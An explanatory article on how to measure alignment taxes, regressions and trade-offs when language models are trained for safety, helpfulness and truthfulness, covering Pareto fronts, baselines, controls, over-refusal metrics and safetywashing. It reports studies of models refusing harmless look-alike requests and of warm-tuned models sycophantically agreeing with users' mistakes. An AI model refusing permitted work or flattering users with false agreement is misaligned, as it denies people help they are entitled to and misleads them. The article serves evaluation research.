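# Measuring trade-offs, regressions and costs when a language model is aligned to several objectives

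## What trade-offs, regressions and alignment costs are

Aligning a language model means training it to behave as its developers and users want, which includes following instructions, telling the truth, refusing to help with serious harm, and being brief when that is useful. These are separate properties, and training that improves one can damage another. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may start refusing harmless ones or get worse at mathematics. Such a loss is called a regression, a term from software testing. Performance lost on other abilities for the sake of alignment is called an alignment tax, or a safety tax when the aim is safety. A trade-off exists when, among the methods compared, more of one property comes with less of another.

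### After pretraining

Pretraining comes first: the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. What comes out knows a great deal and is hard to put to use. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give a telling case from OpenAI's GPT-3. When they requested, in French, a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, the model produced three more story assignments, since one assignment is a plausible thing to find after another. Their own model, InstructGPT, began the story. (They chose the prompt to make the point, though they did not choose among the answers.)

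The difference lies in post-training, which for InstructGPT had three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. Second, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict, as a single number, how much the contractors would like any answer. The third step was reinforcement learning, in which the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, most often with direct preference optimisation.

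A reward model gives a single score for how well people like a response, but that judgment combines several objectives. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed that an aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They expected these objectives to conflict, for example when a user wants help with an act that would harm others. The InstructGPT team faced such conflicts and prioritized the objectives differently in training and evaluation. Its contractors put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models.

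Post-training should also leave some abilities unchanged. Developers don't use reinforcement learning on human preferences to improve translation or reading comprehension, but they expect the model to remain as good at both.

### One score for each objective

Tracking all this requires a score vector, which is a list of scores, one for each objective. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) gives a real example. The model is Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with an added layer that strengthens alignment by an adjustable amount. Below, strength 0 represents the old model and strength 2 represents the new one.

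| Objective (test) | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.78 | 60.01 | +0.23 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 57.01 | 54.74 | −2.27 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 54.29 | 61.07 | +6.78 |
| Average | 57.03 | 58.61 | +1.58 |

The average rises by a point and a half while arithmetic falls by more than two. A reader who saw only the bottom row would call the new model an improvement and miss the drop in arithmetic. The average also depends heavily on which tests it includes. Scores on a fourth test, of knowledge in Chinese, rise by about half a point, and the average of all four still rises by 1.3 points. Without truthfulness, which is close to what the reward signal was training the model to do, the average of the remaining three falls by half a point.

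Some definitions of forgetting hide losses in individual skills. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the forgetting that alignment causes as the fall in a model's mean score over a suite of general benchmarks, so a ten-point loss in arithmetic and a ten-point gain in trivia count as no forgetting. Even when the average does fall, it can hide which skills got worse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies the effect of adding more discussion of well-behaved AI to pretraining text, reports an average loss of 2 to 4 percentage points. Scores on general knowledge and instruction following hardly changed, while some models got worse on reasoning tests such as PIQA, which covers everyday physical common sense. The paper calls the loss "minimal", but whether it is depends on how much a user needs those reasoning skills.

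A scalarisation is any rule that turns several scores into one number, and an average is the simplest. Usually the rule is a weighted sum, so which model ranks higher depends on the weights. If a company that sells mathematics tutoring gives arithmetic 70 per cent of the weight in the table above and splits the rest evenly, the scores stay the same but the old model now leads by about half a point.

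Training needs a single number as well, because the optimiser has to know which way is up. InstructGPT's final version maximised a sum of this form:

$$\text{reward} \;-\; \beta \times \text{drift} \;+\; \gamma \times \text{fit to pretraining text}$$

Reward is the reward model's score, drift measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from those of the instruction-tuned model, and fit is the log-probability that the model still gives to ordinary pretraining text. The researchers chose the weights β and γ. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) object that weighted sums can favour some objectives and neglect others, and that the choice of weights matters a great deal but is often subjective.

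One comparison needs no weights. A model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In the table neither model dominates: the new one wins on truthfulness, the old one on arithmetic. (Noise in the scores makes dominance harder to establish than this suggests.)

Suppose each model is a dot on a chart, with safety on the horizontal axis and reasoning on the vertical axis. One model dominates another if it scores higher on both. If model A scores 50 on safety and 80 on reasoning, model B scores 90 and 65, and model C scores 85 and 60, then B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front, and with enough of them the front traces a line that falls from upper left to lower right. Now suppose a new model D scores 88 and 79. It dominates neither A nor B, but it pushes the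 front outward between them and makes the trade-off look much milder. Moving from A to B gives up 15 points of reasoning for 40 of safety, while moving from A to D gives up 1 point for 38. The front describes only the models on the chart, so it can move whenever a new one is added.

### The phrase "alignment tax"

The idea of an alignment tax came before any measurement of it. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a 2017 essay, listed as further reading on EA Forum's *alignment tax* page, Yudkowsky had written about the extra development time that aligning a very capable AI would take. The early sense of the term was broad. LessWrong's *alignment tax* page includes developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. The two extremes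 it describes are "No Tax", where alignment loses nothing and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and "Max Tax", where alignment loses everything.

Askell and colleagues tested for an alignment tax in December 2021. Their alignment method was only a prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, so they could easily measure the tax by comparing test scores with and without the prompt. On two Python programming tests, the prompt made the smaller models markedly worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, so the paper reports these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small loss that did not depend much on model size. But changing the format of the Lambada questions moved the scores far more than the prompt did, which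 is a reason to be careful with small taxes measured in a single test format. Askell and colleagues also warned that heavier interventions than a prompt might well reduce performance.

Three months later, Ouyang and colleagues reported that after reinforcement learning their model did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a passage), and on French-to-English translation. They said an alignment tax matters because it gives people an incentive to use the unaligned model if it is more capable at the task they care about.

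Jan Leike, a member of that team, later distinguished three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: lost performance, the effort and expense of development, and the delay before release. These can differ widely for the same model. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used under 2 per cent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, but Leike roughly guessed that the whole development cost was 5 to 20 per cent of GPT-3's, and the pipeline took about nine months. Most studies since then have measured performance. Leike defines the performance tax separately for each capability, so a model can have a tax on translation and a negative tax, meaning a gain, on another capability.

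### Three questions under one name

Even in this narrower sense, the phrase covers three different questions: whether anything got worse, how much was lost in exchange for the gain, and whether the gain was possible without the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". This definition assumes, before any measurement, that the gain is impossible without the loss.

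The easiest question to answer is whether something got worse. This takes a baseline, a test and enough answers to rule out luck, but someone also has to think to test for it. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested an ability that few developers train for: predicting what people will do. They took 120 pairs of models, each a pretrained model and its aligned version from the same provider, and compared their predictions with 10,050 decisions that real people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. The pretrained model predicted better in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. Aligned models did better in one-shot games, winning about four comparisons for each one they lost, and on simple lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment pulls predictions towards how people think one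 ought to act, which fits simple choices but fails once players start to bluff and retaliate. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports effects in the same direction across model families, although they are small on average.

A tally of 213 to 22 shows how often the aligned model was worse, but not how much it lost or what was gained in return, which are questions of alignment cost. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the general score before safety training minus the score after. This measures the size of the loss, but it treats a three-point loss the same whether safety improved a lot or hardly at all. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing a safety target and measuring how much capability is lost in reaching it. Leike prefers to measure the tax in computing power. If the aligned model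 has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its old score, the tax is 100 per cent. Whatever the unit, the cost cannot be inferred from the gain alone. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) tested four models under several alignment methods and found that similar gains on the targeted value could come with very different changes in the model's other values.

The third question is whether the loss was necessary. One model that gains safety and keeps its reasoning ability is enough to refute the claim that the loss was unavoidable, at least for that kind of model and those tests. Finding that every model tested so far lost reasoning ability would not establish the claim, because a new method might do better. We can therefore answer the first two questions directly from the scores of existing models, but the third only for methods that have been tried.

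The InstructGPT team tried two ways to remove their model's alignment tax. They first raised β, the weight that holds the model close to its starting point. The reward fell significantly, and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. This result alone would have suggested a stubborn conflict between pleasing people and reading comprehension. They then raised γ, which mixes pretraining text back into the training. This reduced the losses on every dataset and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, while contractors' preferences stayed about the same. Some loss on DROP, SQuAD and translation remained. Most of the tax had therefore come from the training method, but the experiment couldn't show whether the rest did too.

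In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction on top. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA also made them safer, and their reasoning stayed close to the original level, with a slight drop in a few cases, such as coding for the largest model. Most of the safety tax on these models, meaning the reasoning ability lost in safety training, therefore came from using full fine-tuning. LoRA no longer helped when they gave safety training to a model tuned for instruction following. They theorize that LoRA works when safety needs a change in only a few directions and the ability to be protected is spread over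 many.

Sometimes a trade-off comes from how the developers have framed the objective. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, point out that when a model is trained either to comply or to refuse, it must refuse too much or risk giving out something harmful on questions with both innocent and dangerous uses. Their method, developed at OpenAI, instead rewards each answer with its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1. This too is a scalarisation, but an unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, whereas in a weighted sum its helpfulness could make up for the harm. In a comparison of two models that differed only in safety training, human reviewers rated 90 per cent of the new model's answers safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained one. They found the new model more helpful in 53 per cent of pairs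 and the refusal-trained one in 30 per cent, with the rest ties. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, although the reviewers did not know which model was which. Automatic grading also found a small regression, with slightly more unsafe answers from the new model to malicious prompts about illegal activity.

Some of the conflict between objectives remains under any training method. One of the paper's examples is a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full, while GPT-5, which had the new training, withheld the figures and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers instead. A licensed fireworks technician now gets less help than before, and so does somebody building a bomb, because both could send the same words. If the model sees only those words, no training method can make it give the technician everything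 and the bomb-maker nothing. We can tell that this trade-off is inherent in the problem by considering what information the model has, which a table of scores would not show.

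## Choosing what to measure and what to compare against

An evaluation can detect a loss only in the abilities and behaviors it tests. Developers will want to test the objectives they trained for to see what improved. They also have to guess which other abilities the training affected, and choose a model to compare the new one with. A poorly chosen comparison model can hide a real regression or show one that alignment didn't cause.

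### Abilities that nobody trained

Reasoning belongs on the list because safety training can reduce it, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman found. But the standard tests of knowledge and reasoning are not enough. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's answers from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content and facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers. The models did about as well as before on general knowledge (MMLU) and school arithmetic (GSM8K), except that the smallest, Llama-8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who ran only these tests would have found little wrong.

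All five models got worse on four other tests. Error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on a test of resistance to conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The overall average rise was 7.4 points, against original error rates of 4 to 35 per cent. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average on any of the four tests when the questions are asked on their own. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open why error rates rose on trivia but mostly didn't on MMLU.

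Ibrahim and colleagues also varied the questions. The gap in error rate between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed deference or admiration. When the user proposed a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Researchers call this readiness to agree with a user's mistakes sycophancy, and OpenAI has withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because of it. A bare trivia question cannot reveal sycophancy, because it contains no opinion to agree with. Tests should therefore include prompts on which the new objective and an old one call for different answers. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice, in which case their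 tests overstate the everyday risk.

Even a well-chosen ability can seem to improve or decline depending on the test items. As the first section described, Shapira and colleagues found that aligned models predict people's choices in repeated games less well than pretrained models do. For each decision, they took the probabilities a model gave to "accept" and "reject" and correlated them with what people had done. In the first round of the bargaining game, aligned models predicted better in 61 comparisons and worse in 32. From the second round on, they predicted better in 4 and worse in 82. A test that used only opening offers would have shown an improvement. The loss was also greater for larger models. In bargaining, the pretrained model's correlation was typically higher by 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters and by 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more. This loss matters to social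 scientists who use language models as stand-ins for experimental subjects, though few chatbot users will care about it.

Calibration can also suffer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that calibration error was 11.5 per cent higher on average in chat models than in base models, which have had only pretraining. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), where lower is better. But this score also rewards accuracy. Suppose model A is right 60 per cent of the time and always gives a confidence of 60 per cent, while model B is right 90 per cent of the time and always gives 99 per cent. A is perfectly calibrated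 and B is overconfident, yet B has the better Brier score, about 0.10 against A's 0.24, because it is right more often. Across the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The direct measure is therefore the better way to test whether training made a model overconfident.

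Some studies measure several of these properties at once. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) started from one instruction-tuned copy of LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, and trained it further by four methods. These were PPO, DPO (direct preference optimisation), KTO (which learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable) and ORPO (which combines preference training with continued imitation of good answers). A larger model then compared each answer with a reference answer, and for most objectives the score is the percentage of answers it judged at least as good. "Proactivity" here means that a model which declines a harmful request also offers a constructive alternative.

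| Model | Safety, familiar prompts | Safety, BeaverTails | Safety, DataAdvisor | Factual accuracy | Conciseness | Proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned only | 86.0 | 60.2 | 38.8 | 74.0 | 61.2 | 53.9 |
| PPO | 95.9 | 86.2 | 98.4 | 77.6 | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| DPO | 96.6 | 91.7 | 98.0 | 76.5 | 43.1 | 94.0 |
| ORPO | 93.4 | 71.2 | 69.4 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 72.8 |
| KTO | 98.0 | 80.3 | 77.3 | 79.7 | 40.1 | 86.3 |

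The familiar prompts come from the same collection as the safety training data, so results on them do not show how well the training generalises. The four methods are within 5 points of one another on these prompts, and KTO leads. The models had not trained on BeaverTails or DataAdvisor. The methods spread over 29 points on DataAdvisor, and KTO is about 21 points behind both PPO and DPO. An evaluation that used only familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of these differences.

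The last three columns, all from familiar prompts, show why the extra objectives are worth testing. DPO and PPO score almost the same on safety, but DPO's refusals are much more helpful, and its answers to ordinary questions are more often too long. Janiak and colleagues conclude that PPO strikes the best balance between brevity and proactivity, but two problems weaken this conclusion. At a low sampling temperature, which makes answers less random, one table puts PPO's conciseness at 64 per cent, while the error rate in another implies 31 per cent. Human annotators also agreed with the judge model about conciseness only 63 per cent of the time. The overall score for diversity, meaning how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ, barely varied between methods, although one of its components fell after every method except ORPO.

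The ranking does not carry over to other models either. DPO had been far ahead on LLaMA, but when Janiak and colleagues repeated the work on Qwen2, leaving out PPO, the DPO model gave harmful answers to 42 per cent of the unfamiliar harmful prompts and the KTO model to about 16 per cent.

### Testing both sides of a refusal

If a safety test contains only harmful requests, a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. The test also needs harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. For example, a model that refuses any request containing the word "kill" will not only refuse to help with murder but also refuse to answer "How do I kill a process that has frozen my laptop?" XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) and OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2025) were built to measure this kind of over-refusal.

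Take a test with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless look-alikes, and three imaginary models:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Permissive | 45 | 95 | 70% | 0.60 |
| Discriminating | 92 | 90 | 91% | 0.91 |

On the harmful half alone, the model that refuses everything is the best of the three. Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns, and it gives that model 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. F1 is a popular way to combine precision (the share of refusals that were warranted) with recall (the share of harmful requests refused):

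$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The model that refuses everything has a higher F1 than the permissive one, even though only the permissive model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones at all. This is because F1 gives no direct credit for answering a harmless request. If a share π of the requests is harmful, a model that refuses every request has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is 2π/(1+π).

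Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found this problem in a published benchmark. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of what an AI agent did, and its headline score is F1. Since 52.7 per cent of the records are labelled unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could distinguish the two kinds of record to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly identified 97 per cent of the harmless records, more than any other model, but scored 0.702, barely higher than the program.

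Including harmless prompts in a safety score helps, but a single number can still mislead. The safety score in Janiak and colleagues' table combines harmlessness, the rate of harmful answers to harmful prompts, and the rate of refusals to harmless ones. The published figures fit an equal weighting of the three. With that weighting, a model that refused everything would score 67, ahead of the instruction-tuned model on both unfamiliar sets and just behind ORPO on DataAdvisor. The instruction-tuned model gave harmful answers to 91 per cent of the DataAdvisor prompts but still scored 38.8, because it almost never refused a harmless request. The two error rates are much easier to interpret when reported side by side.

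The harmless prompts must also be hard enough to reveal false refusals. Most of the models that Janiak and colleagues trained refused fewer than 3 per cent of harmless prompts, but those prompts came from general instruction sets, with requests that few models would refuse, such as estimating how long it takes to paint a room. During training, the team saw false refusals rise steeply once PPO had moved the model beyond a certain distance from its starting point, so they tuned the drift penalty to stay below that distance. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would have been a better test of whether this worked.

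Plotting one rate against the other across several models can show a trade-off that disappears when more models are added. Wang and colleagues compared the share of harmless records that a model cleared on R-Judge with its score on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Among their first seven models the rank correlation was −0.64, so models that were better at avoiding harm seemed worse at recognising harmless behaviour. (Rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.) With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew sets of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a pattern as strong as the first one could easily have come from the choice of models.

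### The baseline

What a difference in scores measures depends on the baseline, the model on the other side of the comparison.

The base model is the right baseline for claims about post-training as a whole, because the difference includes the effects of instruction tuning, preference training, safety training and anything else the developer did after pretraining. Shapira and colleagues used it for this reason. However, base models are not trained to converse, so the prompt format can determine the result. The main comparison used each model's usual format, plain text for the base models and a chat layout for the aligned ones. When the team then gave both models plain text, and later gave both the chat layout, the base models still won about five comparisons for every one they lost, down from nearly ten. Some of the original margin may therefore have come from the format, but most of the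 effect did not.

Other prompts would have made the comparison misleading. The standard prompt ended with the beginning of a structured answer for the model to complete. When Shapira and colleagues used a looser ending, the probability that base models assigned to the permitted answers fell from about 90 per cent to under 10 per cent. They left the looser prompts out of their results. An evaluator who had tried only those prompts might have concluded that base models could not do the task and that alignment had taught them to do it.

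A company deciding whether to replace a model should compare the new model with the previous release, since that is what its customers would be giving up. This comparison can show that something got worse but rarely why, because two releases may differ in size, pretraining data and a dozen stages of post-training. Comparing the new model with the checkpoint from just before the stage in question makes the cause easier to identify, provided that only one thing changed in between. In Janiak and colleagues' experiment, both the method and the data changed. The instruction-tuned model was trained only on general instructions, while all four alignment methods also used safety data, so DPO's rise from 38.8 to 98.0 on DataAdvisor reflects the method and the new data together. Comparing DPO with KTO better isolates the effect of the method, because both used the same data.

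Even when only one stage separates the two models, the loss may come from fine-tuning itself, because any further training can disturb what a model has learned. To separate this effect from that of the alignment objective, researchers need a control, which is a copy of the original model given the same amount of training on similar material that lacks the property under study. If the original model gets 20 per cent of questions wrong, the aligned model 28 per cent and the control 22 per cent, then fine-tuning in general accounts for 2 of the 8 points lost and the alignment objective for the other 6.

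Ibrahim and colleagues built such a control for three of their five models. They rewrote the same conversations in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral, and fine-tuned the models on these versions instead. Compared with the originals, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of the conditions. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning process itself did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The team also checked answer length, because the warm models wrote shorter answers (734 characters on average against 877) and shorter answers tended to contain more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the warm models' extra errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

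The control has weaknesses. Cold is also a style, and if directness helps a model contradict a mistaken user, the gap between warm and cold will overstate the harm from warmth. A copy trained on the original answers would have been more neutral. GPT-4o's cold version also needed a lower learning rate than its warm one because its training was unstable, so the two runs did not match exactly. Llama-8B had no cold version, so we can't tell whether its loss of 8.6 points on MMLU came from warmth or from fine-tuning a small model on anything.

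### Safety scores that follow capability

Some tests with a safety label mostly measure how capable a model is. In that case a developer can train a larger model, watch its "safety" score rise and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. To find out which tests were open to this, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and put them on a common scale in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then computed the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. Each model's capability score is its position along that direction:

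$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot \text{PC}_1)_i$$

Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and each safety test, after turning every test round so that higher meant safer.

| Test | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
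| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and by that standard the first three rows are also ability tests. The last row has the opposite sign, meaning that the more capable chat models in this group were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge follow capability while scores on tests of behaviour often don't, but they advise against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation with capability.

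Anyone studying regressions risks counting one ability twice. If a score vector contains MMLU, TruthfulQA and ETHICS, a general gain in knowledge will raise all three and can hide a real loss of safety in the average. But a correlation across models does not explain a change within one model. In the first section's table, TruthfulQA rose by nearly 7 points after realignment while arithmetic fell and general knowledge hardly moved, so greater capability is a poor explanation for the rise. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction for the Brier score. They accept that it may be a sound way to compare calibration techniques on a single model, but object to using it across models.

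A high correlation with capability does not make a property unimportant either. Users benefit from a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, whether it learned this from alignment or from more pretraining. The correlation only undermines the claim that safety work produced a gain that scaling alone would not have. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help somebody do harm, so some entanglement between safety and capability is to be expected.

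Work on newer models supports the warning and complicates it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Two bias tests often ranked models no more alike than a bias test and a reasoning test did, although they should if the labels are meaningful. Safety tests with the same label were often only weakly correlated, and tests sometimes agreed more closely when they shared a format than when they shared a subject. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, followed the reasoning tests more closely than the other bias tests, yet this score is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new commercial model. (Ren and colleagues had already found a correlation of 0.77 with capability for BBQ's unambiguous questions.) Showing that a model has become more biased therefore requires more than one bias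 test.

Wang and colleagues found that whether a safety score tracks general knowledge can depend on the scoring rule. On R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71 for balanced accuracy but only 0.16 for the share of harmless records that a model cleared. The second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tested, so a check for safetywashing also needs a good number of models. Some safety scores measured more than knowledge. After adjustment for MMLU and a harder science test, AgentHarm still had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. However, both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and with 19 models the plausible range for the correlation was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

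Low capability can also look like safety. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest of the 18 models, got the top score of 0.89. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm records refusals separately, so developers can compare them with the task scores to see whether a model refused harmful tasks or failed at them.

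## Checking that the scorer and the test format do not mislead

A score depends on the model, but also on how the test puts the question and on the scorer, which may be an answer key, a reward model, a judge model or a human rater. If each score is the model's true level plus some error, then the change from an old model to a new one is

$$\text{observed change} = \text{true change} + (\text{error}_{\text{new}} - \text{error}_{\text{old}})$$

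Scoring errors distort the comparison when they differ between the two models. A judge that marks every answer ten points too low does no harm, because the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Alignment training often produces uneven errors, since it can make answers longer or friendlier and accustom the model to one prompt layout.

### The same grammar tested two ways

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, asked whether post-training weakens a model's grammar in 101 languages. They used MultiBLiMP, a collection of 121,305 sentence pairs that differ in one inflection, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". In the direct test, a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. In the explicit test, the prompt shows both sentences, asks which is grammatical and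 tells the model to reply with 1 or 2. Guessing scores 50 per cent on either test. These are the results for the largest model in each of six families, before and after post-training:

| Model | Direct probability | Change | Explicit question | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 85.56 → 76.09 | −9.47 | 84.38 → 82.33 | −2.05 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 84.17 → 79.46 | −4.71 | 73.17 → 74.02 | +0.85 |
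| Qwen 3 (30B) | 80.37 → 78.14 | −2.23 | 71.40 → 68.67 | −2.73 |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 76.68 → 74.61 | −2.07 | 55.01 → 54.77 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 80.88 → 79.19 | −1.69 | 54.51 → 57.31 | +2.80 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 83.45 → 82.44 | −1.01 | 81.91 → 80.48 | −1.43 |

The direct test, which uses sentence probabilities, shows a loss in every family. On the explicit question, Gemma 4's loss shrinks from 9.5 points to about 2, Llama 3 appears to gain nearly 3, and Gemma 3's gain is small enough to be noise. Sentence probabilities show which form a model is more likely to write, while the explicit question also tests whether the model can follow an instruction and reply with a bare digit. Post-training teaches that skill, so better instruction following can hide worse grammar. Llama 3's score on the explicit question also had little room to fall, because its base model was barely above chance.

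One of the smaller models, Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, shows the opposite pattern. Post-training seems to improve its grammar by 6 points on the direct test (72.2 to 78.2) and to damage it by 19.5 points on the explicit question (70.2 to 50.7). Neither figure reliably measures the effect on grammar. The post-trained model does no better than guessing on the explicit question, but it still prefers the right sentence 78 per cent of the time on the direct test, so it can't have lost that ability. The base model's direct score rises from 72 to 82 when a short introduction in the target language, such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch", precedes the test sentence. When both models are given that introduction, post-training lowers the direct score by about 2 points.

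Training and format also changed together in the direct test. Base models saw the sentences as raw text, while post-trained models saw them inside a chat template, the layout that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Chen and Jumelet wanted each model in its usual format, which is reasonable, but the template itself may disturb sentence probabilities. Some of Gemma 4's 9.5 points could come from that. To separate the two effects, an evaluator can run both models in both formats, as Shapira and colleagues did for predictions of human choices. Suppose the results were these (the numbers are invented):

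| | Raw text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86 | 80 |
| Post-trained model | 83 | 76 |

The loss is 10 points when each model is tested in its usual format, but 3 or 4 points when the models are tested in the same format. The template accounts for the rest.

A test can also understate a loss when scores are already close to chance. Averaged over the six models, direct accuracy fell by 3.3 points in the seven languages with the most text on the web and by 2.8 points in the 36 with the least, so the rarer languages seem to have suffered slightly less. But the common languages started at 97.9 per cent and the rare ones at 65.3, where guessing gives 50. The common languages lost about 7 per cent of what the models knew beyond guessing, and the rare ones about 18 per cent. Chen and Jumelet therefore divide each loss by the base model's margin over chance:

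$$\text{normalised loss} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{base}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{post-trained}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{base}} - 50}$$

An early public argument about regressions involved the same kinds of problem. In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and the share of its programs that ran without changes from 52 to 10 per cent. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had recorded a change in which answer the model tended to guess. The June version had also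 started to wrap its programs in formatting marks that display code neatly in a chat window. The test submitted these marks along with the code, which stopped the programs from running, and did not check whether the code itself was correct.

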